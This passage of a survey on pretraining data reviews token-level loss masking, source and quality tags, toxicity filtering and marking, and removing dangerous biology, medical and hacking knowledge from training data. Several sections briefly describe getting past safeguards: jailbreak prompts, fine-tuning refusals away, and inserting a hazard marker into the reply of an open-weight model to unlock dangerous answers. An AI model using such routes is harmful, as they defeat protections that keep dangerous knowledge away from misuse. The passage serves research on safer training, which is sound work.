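No one appears to have published a test of token selection for general quality in a large model trained from scratch. Lin and colleagues started with pretrained models of at most 7 billion parameters and trained them on fewer than 100 billion additional tokens. Bal and colleagues trained from scratch, but their models had at most 1.5 billion parameters. By comparison, Marin planned to train its 535-billion-parameter model on 18 trillion tokens. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) found that filtering tokens during pretraining beat filtering documents at every scale it tested, but its aim was to remove a particular capability.

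Helm and colleagues point out that their scores require a good language model, so a model trained from scratch, unlike one being trained further, can't score its own tokens early in the run. A separate reference model can score them instead without adding much computation. By the usual estimate, running one a tenth the size of the main model would add about 3%. In Helm and colleagues' tests, a 1-billion-parameter model worked about as well for scoring as the original 8-billion-parameter model.

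Lin and colleagues got weaker results with a small reference model. When TinyLlama selected the tokens for Llama 2 7B, the larger model scored 29.8 on GSM8K, compared with 28.4 after ordinary training. That 1.4-point gain is far below the 24 points that Mistral gained with a reference model of its own size, though the two base models also differ. Lin and colleagues add that very large models trained on very large corpora may learn to focus on useful text without any selection, so the benefit might shrink with scale.

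## Does a zero weight undo the harm of a bad token?

When Rho-1 or ESLM drops a token from the loss, the model no longer learns to predict that token but still learns to use it as context for predicting the tokens that follow. A loss weight changes only how strongly the model learns to predict the token itself. If a bad token does most of its damage as context, a weight of zero will do little good, even when the developer knows exactly which tokens are bad.

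### Separating the two roles

Yuan and colleagues measured the roles separately in *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining*. They wrote the usual loss with two copies of the text, a context stream c that the model reads and a target stream y that it learns to predict:

$$L(\theta; c, y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p_\theta(y_i \mid c_{<i})$$

In ordinary training, the two streams are identical. Yuan and colleagues replaced about 10% of the tokens in one stream, in both or in neither:

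| Condition | Text the model reads | Tokens it learns to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Original | Original |
| Target-only | Original | Corrupted |
| Context-only | Corrupted | Original |
| Both, as in ordinary training on bad text | Corrupted | Corrupted |

For each kind of error, the three noisy conditions used the same wrong tokens in the same places, so they differed only in the role the errors played. Damage is the increase in loss on clean held-out text compared with a model trained on clean text.

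The errors were either random or predictable. Random errors came from anywhere in the vocabulary. For predictable errors, a small language model ranked the tokens that might come next, and the replacement came from ranks 10 to 50, since the top ranks often contain the original word or a close variant. Only whole words of at least four letters qualified. Neither method used the text after the error.

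The main experiment trained GPT-2-large, which has 774 million parameters, on 9 billion tokens. At 128 sampled positions, a model trained on clean text had an average loss of 4.0 on the original tokens, 6.6 on predictable errors and 17.4 on random errors. A loss of 6.6 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 700, and 17.4 to about 1 in 36 million.

Despite this difference, the two kinds of error did similar damage when they served as both targets and context, because predictable errors did less damage than random ones as targets but more as context. Yuan and colleagues tested the roles separately and compared the resulting models on 19,531 passages of test text. With predictable errors, the context-only model did worse than the target-only model on 95.1% of passages. With random errors, it did better on 99.6%.

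The same reversal appeared in SmolLM2 models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters and in pretrained Qwen3 models with up to 4 billion. At a 10% error rate, predictable errors used as targets raised the loss by 0.06 to 0.09 less than random errors did. When the errors were used as context, the predictable ones raised it by 0.04 to 0.07 more. At a 3% error rate, the gaps shrank to 0.03 for targets and 0.01 for context.

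### One sentence in both roles

In the sentence "He plugged in the guitar and played a chord", a predictable error might replace "guitar" with "laptop", and a random one might replace it with "isotope".

When a random word like "isotope" is the target, the model learns to give some probability to noise, as with Peng and Jin's corrupted targets. This adds 0.11 to the loss when a tenth of all targets are random. Plausible errors add less, because they are often words that would be right in another sentence with the same opening. At the same error rate, if a given word appears half as often among the errors as in real text, its probability falls by only 5%, which adds 0.05 to the loss.

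As context, "laptop" does more harm than "isotope". The model reads "He plugged in the laptop" and has to predict "and played a chord". In clean text, "laptop" is good evidence that files or a screen will come up soon. After enough misleading examples, the model probably learns to rely less on such words, even in clean text. "Isotope" is so out of place after "plugged in the" that the model can learn to ignore it there and still use it normally in a chemistry article.

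In a further experiment that supports part of this explanation, Yuan and colleagues chose replacements by how well they fitted the text on each side. "Amplifier" would fit both sides of the example, while "laptop" fits only the words before it. When the replacement was the token being predicted, a better fit to the preceding text reduced the damage by about the same amount whether or not the word also fitted what followed. When the replacement was context for later tokens, a better fit to the preceding text reduced the damage slightly if the word also fitted what followed, and increased it if the word did not. Selecting tokens by loss or excess loss cannot detect this harm, because neither score takes into account the text after the token.

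### Masking an error or marking it

Yuan and colleagues then compared two remedies for predictable errors, giving the training program a perfect list of the bad positions. The first was loss masking, which gave each bad token a weight of zero. The other kept every loss but added a reliability flag to the input. A language model represents each token zᵢ as a list of numbers e(zᵢ), called an embedding, and the flag adds one of two learned lists to it:

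$$h_i = e(z_i) + s\, r_{m_i}$$

Here mᵢ is 1 for a bad token and 0 for a good one, and s, set to 0.5, controls the flag's strength. The model predicts "laptop" before it receives that token's flag, so the flag affects only later predictions. During testing, every token carries the "reliable" flag.

The score is the share of the damage that each remedy removed. Zero means no better than training on the errors with no remedy, and 100% means as good as training on clean text:

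| Remedy | GPT-2-large, 1 billion tokens | SmolLM2, 3 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mask the loss on bad tokens | −13% | −0.3% |
| Flag bad tokens in the input | 39% | 41% |

On GPT-2, flags at random positions recovered −1%, so the benefit came from knowing which tokens were bad. The mask used the same information but failed. It made GPT-2 slightly worse, perhaps because it removed about a tenth of all targets and a model can still learn something from a plausible wrong word. "Laptop" is wrong in the example, but it correctly shows that a noun for an electrical device can follow "plugged in the".

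A developer could also remove both roles by replacing the token with a placeholder. When *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* applied this to medical text, retraining the model to recover the lost knowledge took about four times as many tokens as it did after masking.

These results are a strong argument against relying on masks, but they come from artificial errors scattered independently through the text. Real mistakes cluster in certain documents and often repeat the same misconception. The intervention runs were also short, at one to three billion tokens. A perfect list of errors is the hardest condition to meet in practice. Predictable errors look much like ordinary words, and many correct tokens, such as a surname the model has not learned yet, have a loss above 6.6. A real detector would miss some errors and flag some good words, so it would probably recover less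 than 40%.

Sometimes the text itself marks which tokens are bad. In another part of the *Physics of Language Models* series, Ye and colleagues trained models on artificial mathematics problems. Before each correct step, the solution had a 50% chance of containing a wrong one, with a special token right after it that meant "go back". Models trained on these solutions averaged 97.5% accuracy with every token in the loss and 97.7% with the wrong steps masked, compared with 91.8% for models trained on error-free solutions. Masking barely changed accuracy, although it did reduce how often the model made and corrected mistakes in its own solutions.

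### What this means for synthetic data

Language models write by choosing one likely token after another, so the text they generate resembles a long run of predictable replacements. To test it as context, Yuan and colleagues had GPT-2-medium take over from a human author for 32 tokens, after which the original text resumed. They measured the average loss on the inserted tokens and the rise in loss on the first human token after them:

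| Inserted text | Loss on inserted tokens | Rise in loss on the next human token |
|---|---|---|
| Generated, always the likeliest token | 1.2 | 9.6 |
| Generated, sampled from all tokens | 3.5 | 8.7 |
| Random tokens | 13.6 | 6.4 |

The easier the inserted text was to predict, the more it worsened the model's predictions of what came next. In training runs, generated text did less damage than random tokens as a target but more as context, the same reversal seen with single-word errors.

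In ordinary training, where the inserted text served as both context and prediction target, model-generated text still did less damage than random tokens. Text sampled from the likeliest tokens that together held 90% of the probability did about a third as much damage. Always choosing the likeliest token helped less. It raised the loss by 0.018, compared with 0.025 for random tokens in the matching run. More varied generation therefore seems safer than always choosing the likeliest token.

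The experiment exaggerates the problem for documents written entirely by AI, since these do not switch back to an unrelated human sentence after 32 tokens. But a model that writes the wrong birth year can go on to calculate the wrong age and place the person in the wrong war, and each token will fit the ones before it. Low loss is therefore weak evidence that synthetic text is good to learn from. Rewriting a human page should be safer than writing freely, because the page already supplies many of the facts.

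In *Understanding the Effect of Noise in LLM Training Data*, Havrilla and Iyer (2024) showed how much harm such spreading errors can do. They fine-tuned a 410-million-parameter model on step-by-step arithmetic. When they changed digits after the solution was complete, the other steps stayed correct, and the model learned addition perfectly even with 70% of the digits wrong in every example. When they changed numbers during the calculation, so that later steps built on the errors, noise levels above 50% destroyed performance on every task. The two noise levels are not strictly comparable, because an error made during the calculation alters many more tokens. Masking only the original mistake would therefore fail here, since the later errors it caused would remain as training targets.

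### Marking the source of a document

Flagging single tokens requires an error detector, but a crawler already knows which website a page came from. *Steerable by Design* (2026) explains why this information is useful with a short formula. If the model doesn't know which source k a text came from, its prediction of the next token y from the text so far, x, is an average over the possible sources:

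$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k p(k \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, k)$$

In the example of Australia's capital, this average gave Canberra 54%. Naming source A removes the uncertainty about the source, so Canberra gets A's own probability of 96%. Allen-Zhu and Li's tag on useful biographies worked in a similar way and greatly reduced the damage from junk.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested this on ordinary web text. They put each page's web domain in front of its text, gave the domain itself no loss, and left domains out for the last 10% of training so that the model would also work without them. The table shows average scores on ten tasks for models with 1.6 billion parameters:

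| Tag in front of each page | Training tokens | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 160 billion | 55.7 |
| None | 240 billion | 56.7 |
| Web domain | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| Web domain, replaced by a random code | 160 billion | 56.7 |
| Topic written by a language model | 160 billion | 56.6 |
| Only the domain's ending, such as "org" | 160 billion | 56.2 |

The tag helped as much as training on 50% more data. Random codes worked just as well as real names, so the tags only had to mark which pages belonged together, not which sites were good. Gao and colleagues ran each setting once, and with about 1,000 questions per task, a one-point gain is only about twice the average's standard error. But they also found gains on two other corpora and for models from 600 million to 8 billion parameters, so the gains are unlikely to be due to chance.

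The final stage without tags was essential, because a model trained with domain tags throughout scored only 50.3 when tested without them. Developers can also use the tags to steer the finished model. Putting a trivia site's address before commonsense questions raised accuracy from 54.7% to 60.9% when the prompt contained no worked examples.

Quality scores can serve as tags too, if they are precise enough. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens with full web addresses matched one trained on 100 billion without them, but coarse quality scores made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025) found that a finer score saved as many training tokens as the address did. The coarse score had only three levels because the worst pages had already been removed from the corpus, while the fine score kept a decimal place. Using the address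 and the score together was no better in the end than using either alone. Part of the benefit may not come from information about the page, since five blank tokens, identical for every document, raised the average score from 46.7 to 47.1, compared with 47.3 for the fine quality score and 47.7 for the address.

Tags can also make a model worse at recognising a source when no tag is present. In *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) trained models on sequences from 32 artificial grammars, half of them tagged with part or all of the grammar's identity, and tested the models without tags. After a prompt of five tokens, a model trained without tags continued correctly 81% of the time, while one trained with full tags never did. With 25 tokens, the scores were 82% and 83%, and a model trained with partial tags reached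 88%. None of the tagged models had a better average loss without tags, and Gao and colleagues likewise found no improvement in loss on web text. A developer whose users write short prompts should therefore test for this weakness.

Some developers already use tags on a large scale. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model with 11 billion active parameters. Each of its training examples began with a readable line giving the content type, language, domain and source. At first, the model learned to predict this line as well as the text. Later, the developers kept the line as context but masked the loss on it.

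### When a mask is enough

Masking works well when the model never reads the bad token. In *Error-Type-Aware Loss Reweighting for Robust Named Entity Recognition with Noisy LLM Labels*, Merdjanovska, Golde and Akbik (2026) studied models that label each word in a sentence as part of a name or not. These models read the sentence but not the labels, which serve only as targets. When the researchers used a corrected copy of the data to find and mask every wrong label, the model did almost as well as one trained on clean labels.

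Without the corrected copy, the wrong labels had to be guessed, and the results depended on how accurate the guesses were. The method masked a label when the model predicted a different one with low confidence. On a biomedical dataset, using one confidence threshold for every kind of label lowered the score from 69.6 to 64.4. Masking only labels suspected of missing a name, with a separate threshold, raised it to 70.7.

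In a pretraining corpus, the closest equivalent is a bad token with nothing after it, such as an advertisement at the foot of a page. Masking its loss removes all its influence, provided that tokens in the next document cannot attend to it. Gao and colleagues blocked attention between documents in all their experiments, which also made training faster. Masking should also work better on gibberish than on plausible mistakes, because a larger share of the harm from random tokens comes from training the model to predict them, but Yuan and colleagues tested masking only on predictable errors.

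## Should toxic and dangerous text be removed, masked or marked?

Masking leaves a bad token in the text the model reads. That is a drawback when the token is a factual error, but it can be useful when the token is an insult that the model should recognise and not repeat. Developers want to stop a model from producing abuse, and they also want to keep it from learning some subjects, such as how to make a pathogen more dangerous. Removing text suits the second aim better than the first, because a model that has read little abuse writes less of it but also recognises it less well and can be harder to correct later.

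### What toxicity filters cost

Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, trained models with 1.5 billion parameters on versions of C4, the cleaned web corpus, from which they had removed different amounts of text. A classifier scored each document for toxicity. They then measured how much toxic text the models wrote and, after fine-tuning, how well they recognised toxic text and answered unrelated questions. The table shows percentage changes from the model trained on all of C4:

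| Text kept | Recognising toxicity | Producing toxicity | Answering questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least toxic 98% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Least toxic 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Least toxic 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Least toxic 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |
| Most toxic 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |

A moderate filter seems worthwhile here. Removing the most toxic quarter of the corpus cut toxic output by about a third and recognition of toxic text by less than 2%. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that some of the loss in question answering may come from having less text to train on. The inverse filter in the last row, which removes the least toxic documents, gave the best recognition on every dataset, so they recommend it to developers of content moderation models.

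Documents that scored high for toxicity were longer than average and scored higher for quality than less toxic ones. Much of this is due to books, which combine careful prose with profanity and sex. A toxicity filter therefore removes novels along with abuse, and it can remove a disproportionate amount of text in some dialects and about some groups. Unlike toxicity filtering, filtering C4 for quality raised toxic output by 7% to 11%, and most of the quality filters slightly improved recognition of toxic text.

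Developers can instead try to reduce a model's toxicity after its initial training, but this is only partly effective. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) introduced a widely used test that gives a model the opening of a text and scores the toxicity of what it writes next. The paper found that further training on selected text made models less likely to produce abuse unprompted, but they could still produce it in response to a prompt.

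### Does toxic text make a model easier to correct?

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, argue that developers should judge a corpus by the finished model, after all the later stages of training and correction. Their case rests on how networks represent concepts. A concept such as toxicity often corresponds to a direction in the network's activations, the numbers it computes while reading. A network has more concepts than dimensions, so some directions must overlap. If vᵢ is the direction for concept i, with length 1, its entanglement is its largest overlap with any other concept:

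$$E_i = \max_{j \ne i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

The entanglement score runs from 0, where a developer can suppress a concept without disturbing any other, to 1, where the concept is inseparable from another. With 12 concepts in four dimensions, the most entangled one must score at least 0.43. In a toy network of that size, concepts that were rare in the training data were more entangled than the rest, and the gap closed as they became more common. If a corpus contains very little abuse, the direction for toxicity might likewise overlap with harmless ideas, and suppressing it would damage those too.

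To test this on language models, Li and colleagues trained models with one billion parameters on a fixed amount of C4, about 20 billion tokens, plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse. They then tried several ways of making the models less toxic. Steering shifts the activations away from the toxic direction while the model is writing. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The table gives toxicity on a scale from 0 to 100, using prompts from a dataset called ToxiGen, and the loss on ordinary web text:

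| Correction | Toxicity, no 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Toxicity, 10% 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 2.60 | 49.5 | 2.62 |
| Prompt asking for respectful text | 32.1 | 2.62 | 29.1 | 2.62 |
| Fine-tuning on instructions | 39.3 | 2.68 | 37.6 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 2.71 | 27.5 | 2.73 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 2.63 | 16.3 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 2.72 | 8.2 | 2.85 |
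| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.88 | 2.6 | 3.23 |

Steering also makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so a fair comparison uses settings with similar loss. Strong steering reduced the clean model's toxicity to 19.8 with a loss of 2.88, while medium steering reduced the 4chan model's toxicity to 8.2 with a loss of 2.85. The 4chan model's advantage was also large with DPO, but it was under two points with ordinary fine-tuning.

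Steering helped most when about 10% of the training text came from 4chan, and helped less beyond that. Without steering, the 4chan model was more toxic than the clean one, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can switch steering off. Li and colleagues also report that strong steering protected the 4chan model better against automated attacks, which succeeded 38.5% of the time, compared with 46% for the clean model. With 200 attack prompts, that gap is only about one and a half standard errors. Larger models might not need added abusive text, because even a filtered corpus of several trillion tokens probably contains more of it than these small models saw.

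### Marking toxic text

Conditional training keeps toxic text in the corpus but labels it. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, describe the procedure:

1. Score every sentence or line of the corpus, for example with a toxicity classifier.
2. Put a "good" marker in front of it if the score reaches a threshold, and a "bad" marker if it does not.
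3. Train on all the text with the next-token loss.
4. When using the model, start from the "good" marker and block the model from producing either marker itself.

The marker works like the name of a source in the example about Australia's capital. Suppose 40% of the continuations of a hostile opening are abusive. An ordinary model learns to write abuse 40% of the time after that opening. If the classifier catches 90% of the abusive continuations and mislabels no decent ones, the text marked "good" contains 4 abusive continuations for every 60 decent ones, so the model writes abuse about 6% of the time when given that marker. Filtering with the same classifier would give the same 6%, but the marked corpus keeps the other 36 abusive continuations, from which the model can learn what abuse looks like.

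Markers reduce a model's general ability. Korbak and colleagues suspect this is because the model has rarely seen text without markers, and they suggest leaving some sentences unmarked. Gao and colleagues, who used web domains as markers, solved the same problem by omitting them for the last tenth of training. Adding markers to an already trained model is harder because it has to learn new vocabulary entries. Its behaviour and abilities were both noticeably worse for the first 100 million tokens.

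*Safety Pretraining* (Maini, Goyal and colleagues, 2025) puts the marker inside the harmful text instead. A special token is inserted at random positions in every unsafe passage, about one for every 20 tokens, and never in safe text. A model that matches these frequencies should give the marker a probability of roughly 5% within unsafe text and almost zero elsewhere. A probability of 2.5% would imply even odds that the passage is unsafe. The developer can therefore use the marker's probability as a warning signal. Safe Beam Search uses it while the model writes, comparing several possible continuations and steering away from those likely to lead to the marker.

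Li and colleagues tested an earlier marking method, which labeled each text as toxic or non-toxic in a sentence placed before it. The method lowered toxicity from 41.4 to 19.0 on ToxiGen, but only from 31.2 to 30.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. Marking may therefore work less reliably on prompts designed to draw out abuse.

### Reading abuse without learning to write it

Wang, Finlayson and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data*, object that markers teach a model to write abuse and then try to suppress it. Somebody with the weights could simply supply the "bad" marker. Their own method, called SLUNG, changes the loss on risky tokens and keeps those tokens in the text that the model reads:

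$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i\,:\,\text{safe}} \log p_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i}) \;-\; \sum_{i\,:\,\text{risky}} f_\theta(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

In the masked version, f is zero, so the model is never trained to predict a risky token. In the unlikelihood version, f is log(1 − p), which penalises the model for making a risky token probable. The penalty is 2.3 when the model gives the token a probability of 90% and 0.01 when the probability is 1%. In both versions, the model still has to interpret an insult to predict the safe words that follow it.

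Wang and colleagues started with a nearly finished one-billion-parameter model whose developers had filtered its training data for toxicity. They trained it on 4 billion more tokens, about 5% of which came from toxic Reddit documents. A classifier scored each sentence in those documents, so the harmless sentences kept their normal loss. To measure recognition, they trained a linear classifier on the model's internal activations.

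Ordinary training on the Reddit documents made the model much more toxic. Models trained with either version of SLUNG produced less toxic text than the ordinarily trained model and recognised abuse better. The original model was the least toxic but the worst at recognising abuse. Training on only the harmless Reddit sentences did not improve recognition, so the gain came from the toxic sentences. SLUNG's advantages persisted after instruction tuning.

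The unlikelihood penalty made the model worse at predicting harmless Reddit text. Perplexity (the exponential of the loss) on that text was 17.9, compared with 17.4 for ordinary training and 17.1 for masking. The penalty seems to have discouraged Reddit's style as well as its insults. Masking also worked better with larger amounts of toxic text.

In a second test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts about invented authors while treating the authors' names as risky:

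| Training | Answers that contain a name | Fully correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 3.5% |
| Ordinary loss | 34.3% | 28.2% |
| Names masked | 4.1% | 20.8% |
| Names penalised | 1.5% | 22.3% |

The untrained model mostly copied names from the questions. The masked model nearly always wrote "he" or "she" instead, even though training did not penalise it for using a name. It still learned about three quarters as many facts as the model trained with the ordinary loss. However, names are easy to locate, and suppressing a few words offers no protection when the facts themselves are dangerous, because the model still learns those facts.

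### Keeping a model ignorant of a subject

Companies usually control dangerous knowledge by training the finished model to refuse certain questions. Users can often get around this with a cleverly worded prompt, known as a jailbreak. If the weights are public, they can also remove the refusals with a little fine-tuning. Neither method can extract knowledge that the model never learned.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes an experiment in removing text related to biological weapons from training data. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without a filter. The filter checked more than 400 million documents against a list of about 6,000 technical terms. One version removed every document that contained at least two of the terms, about a tenth of the data. Another sent those documents to a classifier for a second check.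 The filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

The best filtered models scored close to chance on WMDP-Bio, a set of about 1,200 multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. Their general abilities were about the same as the unfiltered model's. After fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of relevant papers, the filtered models improved but still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. By contrast, a safeguard added to a finished model failed after slight tampering, and even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text weakened it.

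However, a filtered model can still use information in its prompt. When EleutherAI supplied the abstract of the relevant paper with each question, the filtered models did almost as well as the unfiltered one. An AI agent that can search the web may therefore recover much of what a filter removed. EleutherAI suggests that a company could make use of this by giving only trusted users access to a database of sensitive material.

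Anthropic's results were weaker. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The filtered model scored 30.8% on dangerous questions, compared with 33.7% for the unfiltered model and 25% for guessing. Filtering thus removed a third of the model's lead over chance without significantly reducing its other abilities. The unfiltered model's score was already close to chance, which left less room for a large effect. A stricter filtering threshold could make the model safer but less useful, with knowledge of ordinary chemistry and biology most at risk.

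They compared six classifiers. One works like Rho-1's excess loss in reverse, flagging a document if a model specialised in weapons text predicts it much better than an ordinary model does. The most accurate classifier on artificial test documents was a large language model following written instructions. Yet when they used it to double-check documents flagged by a smaller, fine-tuned classifier, the resulting model did slightly better on the dangerous questions than one trained without any filter, probably because real web pages differ too much from the artificial documents for the classifier's accuracy to carry over. More generally, data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned.

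### Filtering medicine token by token

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject because their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to show dangerous abilities. They aimed to remove medicine while keeping nearby subjects such as biology.

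Labelling individual tokens is difficult, since "virus" can refer to influenza or to a computer program. Rathi and Radford did it in four steps:

1. They took a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activations into thousands of separate features, and had a language model describe each feature. About 600 features concerned medicine.
2. They labelled a token as medical if at least two of those features were unusually active, meaning four standard deviations above their averages.
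3. They extended each label to neighbouring tokens with at least one active medical feature, so that "insert the catheter" counts as medical in full.
4. They trained a small, cheap classifier on 8.2 million tokens, half of them medical, and ran it over the whole corpus.

The classifier combines two small language models, one reading left to right and the other right to left, so it can use the words on both sides of a token. On web pages, it scored 0.89 out of 1 on F1, which balances missed tokens against false alarms.

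Rathi and Radford then either masked the loss on medical tokens or removed them by putting a placeholder in their position. To measure the effect, they asked how much computation an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text equally well:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computation used by the filtered model}}{\text{computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

For the largest models, the slowdown was more than 7,000-fold for token removal and about 30-fold for document filtering. When the number of training tokens grows in proportion to a model's size, training computation grows with the square of the size. A 30-fold slowdown therefore leaves a model of 1.8 billion parameters with the medical knowledge of an unfiltered model of about 330 million, and a 7,000-fold slowdown leaves it with that of an unfiltered model of about 20 million. The smallest unfiltered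 model had 61 million parameters, so the 7,000-fold figure probably depends on extrapolating the measured trend, and its exact size is uncertain.

The slowdown also grew with model size for both kinds of filter, which is encouraging for larger models. At equal medical loss, token filtering harmed prediction of biology papers less than document filtering did. But loss may overstate the effect of methods that act directly on it, so Rathi and Radford also gave their largest models exams. The filtered models scored about as well as guessing on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects. In free-form answers to health questions, token filtering reduced correctness by a factor of ten or more, and one model's answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria.

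Relearning was slower too. Restoring the medical knowledge of a model with 1.8 billion parameters took 13 times as many tokens after token removal as after RMU, a leading method for erasing knowledge from a finished model. It took 3 times as many after masking and 1.5 times as many after document filtering.

When Rathi and Radford flipped labels at random, even a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. They compensated by removing more text. A looser definition of "medical" catches nearly all the medical tokens along with many harmless ones. A large enough model can learn the harmless subjects from what remains, though it loses some general ability. Classifiers trained on labels for whole sentences or documents worked almost as well as those trained on labels for individual tokens. Very large models could still learn a dangerous subject from the few passages the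 filter misses.

### Why the filtered models still learned to refuse

Rathi and Radford tested whether a model ignorant of medicine would be bad at recognising medical questions, and so bad at refusing them, as the toxicity experiments suggest. They trained their largest models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. The model trained with token removal refused health questions twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The model trained with masking refused slightly less often than the unfiltered one. Document filtering did badly, because the model refused ordinary questions almost as often as health questions.

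Their explanation is that the two tasks differ. A toxic remark consists mostly of familiar words and is toxic because of how they are combined and whom they target, which a model needs examples to learn. A medical question contains words such as "catheter" that a filtered model has hardly been trained on, so the model only has to separate familiar words from unfamiliar ones. In a further test that supports this explanation, the filtered models distinguished medical from non-medical tokens nearly as well as the unfiltered ones, but were worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. A developer could therefore teach such a model to refuse all medical questions, but would struggle to make it answer questions about one branch of medicine and refuse those about another.

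### Marking dangerous text instead

Biology often requires that finer distinction, since the same virology can help someone design a vaccine or a weapon. Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, propose Token Inoculation, which keeps the dangerous text and marks it. They take a finished model and continue its training on biology papers, with a special marker before each sentence whose hazard score exceeds a threshold. Then they fine-tune it on 2,000 dangerous questions with the marker, each followed by the correct answer, and on 500 of the same questions without the marker, each followed by a refusal. The marker is absent when the model is in use, so the model refuses dangerous questions.

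For a model with 14 billion parameters, Lee and colleagues compared this with refusal training alone and with RMU. The general score averages biology, virology and non-scientific subjects:

| Method | WMDP-Bio | General score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 79.2% | 79.7% |
| Token Inoculation | 17.9% | 74.2% |
| Refusal training alone | 1.9% | 47.9% |
| RMU | 22.9% | 72.7% |

A score below 25% is possible because a refusal counts as a wrong answer. Refusal training alone blocked more dangerous questions, but it also made the model refuse 97 of 166 ordinary virology questions, compared with 33 for Token Inoculation. Token Inoculation's advantage over RMU is small in this table and clearer when the models write out their answers. The RMU model rarely refused and mostly gave wrong answers, but a wrong answer can still contain dangerous information. At least one AI judge found usable dangerous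 detail in 13.8% of all the RMU model's responses, compared with 6.9% for Token Inoculation. Results also varied between models, with the 14-billion-parameter model keeping 93% of its general score and Llama 3.1 8B keeping 78%.

Most of the benefit seems to come from fine-tuning on the answers and refusals together. On a combined measure of safety and usefulness from 0 to 1, the method scored 0.83 with marked sentences in the biology papers and 0.70 without them, compared with 0.69 for RMU. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues varied how many of the answers taught after the marker were correct. Models that retained more dangerous knowledge were better at refusing only the dangerous questions, with a rank correlation of 0.54 over 24 runs. This agrees with the toxicity research, and it does not contradict Rathi and Radford, because their models had to refuse a whole subject rather than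 only its dangerous part.

The method has a dual-use risk, because the knowledge stays in the model and training has taught the model to give dangerous answers after the marker. Lee and colleagues rely on the company that runs the model to control where the marker can appear. The marker works at the start of the model's reply, where users cannot write, and typing it into a question made refusals slightly more common. But anyone with the weights could insert it at the start of the reply. Lee and colleagues therefore assume that the model stays on the company's servers, and they acknowledge that an open-weight release would also need defences that act on the weights. They regard the method as one safeguard among several. Removal remains the safer choice for open-weight models.

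### Removing hacking material from Kimi K3.1 Pro

In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data of a very large open-weight model to limit misuse, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*. On a test of exploiting real software flaws, a version trained without these cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, the released model solved 81%, and its predecessor, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the uncut version's gain over Kimi K3.

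Details in Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) help to explain the modest effect. Moonshot removed security material from a middle stage of training and from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. It kept general programming tasks. K3.1 Pro appears to share its base with Kimi K3, so it probably inherited whatever K3 learned about security in its first stage of training. Each test also supplied the program's source code and a hint, much as EleutherAI's open-book questions supplied the relevant abstract.

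Hacking also depends more on skill than on facts. Without knowing how a pathogen spreads, a model has little to reason from, but a model that can read and debug complex programs can find many flaws without having studied attacks. Removing that ability would remove much of what makes the model useful. Moonshot said it aimed only to avoid extending what freely available models can do. The cuts made a difference by that standard, because DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash scored 85.7% on the same test, below the uncut version of Kimi and above the released one.

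## Should every step of a trajectory count equally?

Automatic tests can often sort trajectories, the records of agents at work, into successes and failures. But each test result covers a whole run, which may contain dozens of decisions, some good and some bad. Many developers keep only the successful runs, yet in two recent experiments this made agents worse. Masking individual mistakes has produced small but consistent gains.

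### Imitation as maximum likelihood

Let h_t be everything an agent has seen and done before step t, a_t the action it takes and o_t the observation that follows. The probability of a whole trajectory τ is

$$p_\theta(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)\; P(o_t \mid h_t, a_t)$$

Here π_θ is the policy, the model's rule for choosing actions, and P describes how the environment responds. Only the policy depends on the parameters θ, so the most likely parameters are those that minimise

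$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t)$$

This method, called behaviour cloning, is maximum likelihood applied to actions, with an equal weight on each. For a language model, an action is a string of tokens, so the sum becomes the usual next-token loss on the text the agent wrote.

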